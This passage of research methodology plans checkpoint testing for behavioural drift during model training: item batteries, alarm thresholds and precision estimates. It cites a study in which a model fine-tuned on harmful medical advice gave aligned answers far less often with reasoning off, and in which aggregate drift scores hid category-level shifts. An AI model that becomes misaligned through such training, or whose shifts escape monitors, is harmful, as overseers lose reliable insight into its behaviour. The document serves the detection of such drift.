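Running the full set of items at every checkpoint is rarely worthwhile. A study can instead run a small battery of perhaps 200 items at each checkpoint and the full set only at stage boundaries, or when behavioural drift passes a preset level. With 40 checkpoints and a full set of 1,000 items, testing everything would take 40,000 item tests, while the small battery takes 8,000. Adding the other 800 items at four stage boundaries and two drift alarms brings the total to 12,800, about a third of the 40,000. Fine-tuned copies, if the study uses them, are then needed at only those six checkpoints.

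With 200 items, the small battery can distinguish a change in the self-specific advantage from noise only if the change exceeds about 9 points. It measures drift much more precisely, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way when the true drift is 10%.

The alarm threshold must be higher than the apparent drift in a null test. The experimenter should compare each checkpoint with the last one that received the full test. If each were compared only with the checkpoint before it, a model that changes on 2% of items at each step might never set off the alarm, even after ten steps. The experimenter should also track how many self-predictions have changed, since training can change them without changing the model's behaviour.

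Kaplan's results show how a drift alarm can miss a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, its self-interested answers barely differed from the copy's. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. The small battery should therefore measure drift separately for each category and, for a model that can reason, with reasoning both on and off.

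Heineman and colleagues found that 16 well-chosen subjects from MMLU, a large exam benchmark, distinguished real differences between models from noise better than the full benchmark did. If the 200 items are selected in a similar way, the selection should use data from an earlier run, because items chosen for a clear trend in the current run will exaggerate that trend.

The same problem arises if a surprising result on the small battery leads to a full test. Kaplan's preliminary run showed an 18-point drop in one kind of behaviour, but new questions written to test it showed a 12-point drop. The developer should base the decision on the 800 items that did not contribute to the surprising result.
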